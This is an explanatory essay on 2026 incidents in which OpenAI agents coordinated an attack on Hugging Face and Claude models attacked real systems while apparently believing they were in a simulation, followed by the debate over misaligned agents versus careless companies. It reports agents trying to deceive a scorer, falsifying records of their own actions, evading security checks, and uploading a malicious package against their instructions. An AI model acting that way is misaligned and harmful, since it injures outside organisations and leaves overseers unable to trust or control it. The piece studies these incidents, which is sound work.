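Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden answers in a way the rules didn't allow. They could have submitted them for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring software checked only the answers. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also examine how they had obtained the answers. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this nonexistent scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about it.

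This mistake is some of the best evidence that the agents' behaviour was directed at a goal. Knowing only the rules of the test and how OpenAI actually scored it would not have been enough to predict the attack. But someone who knew what the agents had concluded about the scorer, and assumed they were trying to pass, could have predicted at least that they would look for ways to fool it. Dennett thought it useful in such situations to describe a machine as having beliefs and goals, whether or not it really has them.

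The behaviour also persisted when individual agents stopped. The agent that set up the message board was running out of its computing budget when another agent, with the same task and a much larger budget, found the board. The older agent sent its notes to the newer one, which carried on the project and issued hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. In Shanahan's account of role-play, the character might be different if the model ran again, but here many separate runs took up the same aim from notes.

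Nobody in the Stanford group's chain of data, training, adaptation and deployment had given the agents the goal of fooling the scorer. OpenAI had told them to use one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another. Because OpenAI did not intend this goal, the attack is a clear case of agentic risk, though a modest one. The agents were still trying to pass the test they had been given, and there is no sign that access to Hugging Face was a goal in itself.

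More strangely, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. One with a large remaining budget hesitated but was talked into it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. That may explain this behaviour, but the investigators were not asked to examine the training.

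The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong. One described it as "outside intended scope" and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the email manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

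At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all small tests that were easy to spot. Their stated purpose was nearly always to fool the imaginary scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though they often tried to get past automated security checks.

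The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the analysis. It made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied without the investigators noticing. It classified 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check this carefully. The evidence for the agents' motives is much weaker than the evidence for the number of messages and the general course of the attack.

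### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's models attacked real organisations without help from other agents. In each of four incidents, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it had no internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. An error in the set-up had given the model access. The incidents spanned seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in its September 2026 assessment. It attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to do harm to complete the task.

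The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic tested whether the model really believed this was a simulation by editing the evidence it saw and restarting it from points in the record. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

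Anthropic also showed pieces of the evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which had no task to finish. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model and the evidence were the same, and the main difference was what had come before. This suggests that being partway through the task affected how the model interpreted the evidence, as it might for a person who badly wants to finish something.

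The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran it from the same part of the record.

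Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic was examining its own products, but its findings are not especially flattering, and METR is now conducting an independent investigation.

According to TechSpot, the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, with no permitted way to succeed, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The average rate can be very low even if the model usually misbehaves in one particular situation, as in the invented example of the blocked steps. Testers have to think of that situation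 in advance, which Anthropic admits it had not done.

### Misaligned agents or careless companies?

Readers of the same accounts disagree about what they show. Some think AI systems pursued their tasks past the limits people had set. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that the attack on Hugging Face "marks a turning point". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, describing this as her personal view. Others think companies ran unreliable software carelessly and then talked about the software.

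| Fact | Agents pursuing tasks past their limits | Careless companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | They found a harmful method themselves | OpenAI trained them to get results and should have expected it |
| Many of the tasks were impossible | They kept going when they should have given up | OpenAI set tasks that nobody could do honestly |
| In June, agents had already misused OpenAI's internal software | New agents rediscovered the trick within days of a clean-up | OpenAI restarted the tests anyway |
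| OpenAI noticed eight days after the attack began | People can't keep up with agents | OpenAI wasn't watching |

Timnit Gebru immediately took the second view. In a post quoted in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), she called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She had expected somebody to go to prison, and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said basic engineering could have prevented the incident. She thought it was convenient for OpenAI to suggest that its models have autonomy or intent, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

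There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. The Stack reported that an OpenAI team had seen agents engaging in "disallowed internet access" a month before the attack and took no decisive action. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, it found out only on 19 July, after other agents had used keys the attackers had left behind to take over part of OpenAI's own computing system.

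Even so, the critics' accounts conflict with the investigators' on a few points. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model was a version trained to comply with every request. If OpenAI had removed every restraint, we could learn little from the attack about models in normal use. But some agents hesitated or refused, so their training still had some effect, though not nearly enough.

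Another disagreement is about whether the agents had permission. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) discusses later incidents in which OpenAI's agents accessed Australian and American government databases. Higgins argued that these actions were unexpected but apparently not restricted, and that AI can't "take independent actions". Whatever the rules were in those cases, the agents in July acted against their instructions, and some of them wrote as much.

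Khlaaf's denial of intent is harder to test. If intent requires a mind, no one can tell from the agents' records whether they had it. The agents were plainly autonomous, though, if autonomy means choosing a long series of steps without a person's direction. The 700 agents divided up the work of a break-in, so "random actions" doesn't describe what they did. Bender had used that phrase for what such systems do two months before the attack, on her podcast with Hanna.

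Better engineering probably would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic says of its own. But that doesn't show what the models were disposed to do, and bad containment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

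As the journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the two readings are compatible, because companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. Newton was replying to people who told him that the attack was a publicity stunt, or that a system without agency is nothing to worry about. The publicity theory is weak, since a company would rarely want its customers to learn that it had accidentally attacked a partner and failed to notice.

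Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand accountability and stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemical. Gebru's complaint is similar, though she had attacked the institute's pause letter in 2023. The comparison also shows that blame isn't enough, because building better safeguards requires finding out what the model can get past.

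Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring and limits on access, both of which OpenAI had neglected. The attack therefore supports their advice, but it also gives reason to doubt their confidence that companies will follow it.

### From parrots to flocks

Some critics have changed their vocabulary to cover agents. In February 2026, Salvaggio's *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* proposed calling a group of agents a "stochastic flock", because it consists of parrots whose outputs feed into one another. He accepted that the systems were getting better at real tasks, but said this did not refute their critics, because their objections had never depended on the technology being useless.

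Most of the harms he listed come from software that nobody has checked. A budgeting program might work for the single man who commissioned it, then cause overdraft fees for a single mother. A small town might use AI to write a rubbish collection scheduler, then discover that the scheduler has been sending residents' requests to a file it deletes every night. In a chain of agents, such errors can build up unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

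Salvaggio's list doesn't include agents that pursue a goal past its limits, although his comparison of a flock to high-speed share-trading programs suggests such agents. Those programs understand nothing, but they pursue profit and respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

Within months he was becoming less willing to apply the parrot image to agents. In *On Flocks*, also on Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he still agreed with the original paper. But when he defended the phrase to a room of people who design agents, he found that many stop listening as soon as they hear it. Reading Mitchell's clarification had also made him doubt that the metaphor should be applied to whole systems.

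Bender answered that the hostility to the phrase had something to do with misogyny, and asked him to consider what allowed him to walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. Bender also objected to his opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors denied. He made only the modest claim that they produce text, code and images, which are sometimes what people asked for. The two seem to have disagreed less about the technology than about how to talk to people who find it useful.

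After the reports on the Hugging Face attack came out in August, Salvaggio used "stochastic flock" again, to argue against the idea that the agents had formed a collective mind. The phrase is useful for this because it emphasizes that the agents were copies of two models, which helps explain why over 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. It is less helpful for explaining what they achieved, because Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

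### A line at full autonomy

Mitchell had written about agents more directly a year earlier. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025), she, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued that the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later.

The paper ranks systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, software only displays or processes the model's output. Further up, the model chooses which of several paths a program takes, then which tools to use, then whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraint. The paper recommends against building systems at this last level but accepts that less autonomous agents can be useful.

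One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly reported that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other sources and recognised it as a false alarm. A fully autonomous system might have had nobody to make that check.

The argument doesn't depend on whether models understand anything or have goals. Whether a system malfunctions or pursues the wrong aim, it is more dangerous when nobody can step in. The argument is therefore a better guide to agents than the parrot metaphor, and many people who worry about losing control of AI could accept it unchanged.

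The scale's weakness is that it measures a model's control over a program, not its power to affect the world. A model that can only choose between two tools, one of which transfers money, may do more harm than a fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed they were running fully autonomous agents on isolated computers. The agents wrote and ran their own code for hours or days with nobody approving each step, and the companies relied on the isolation to prevent harm.
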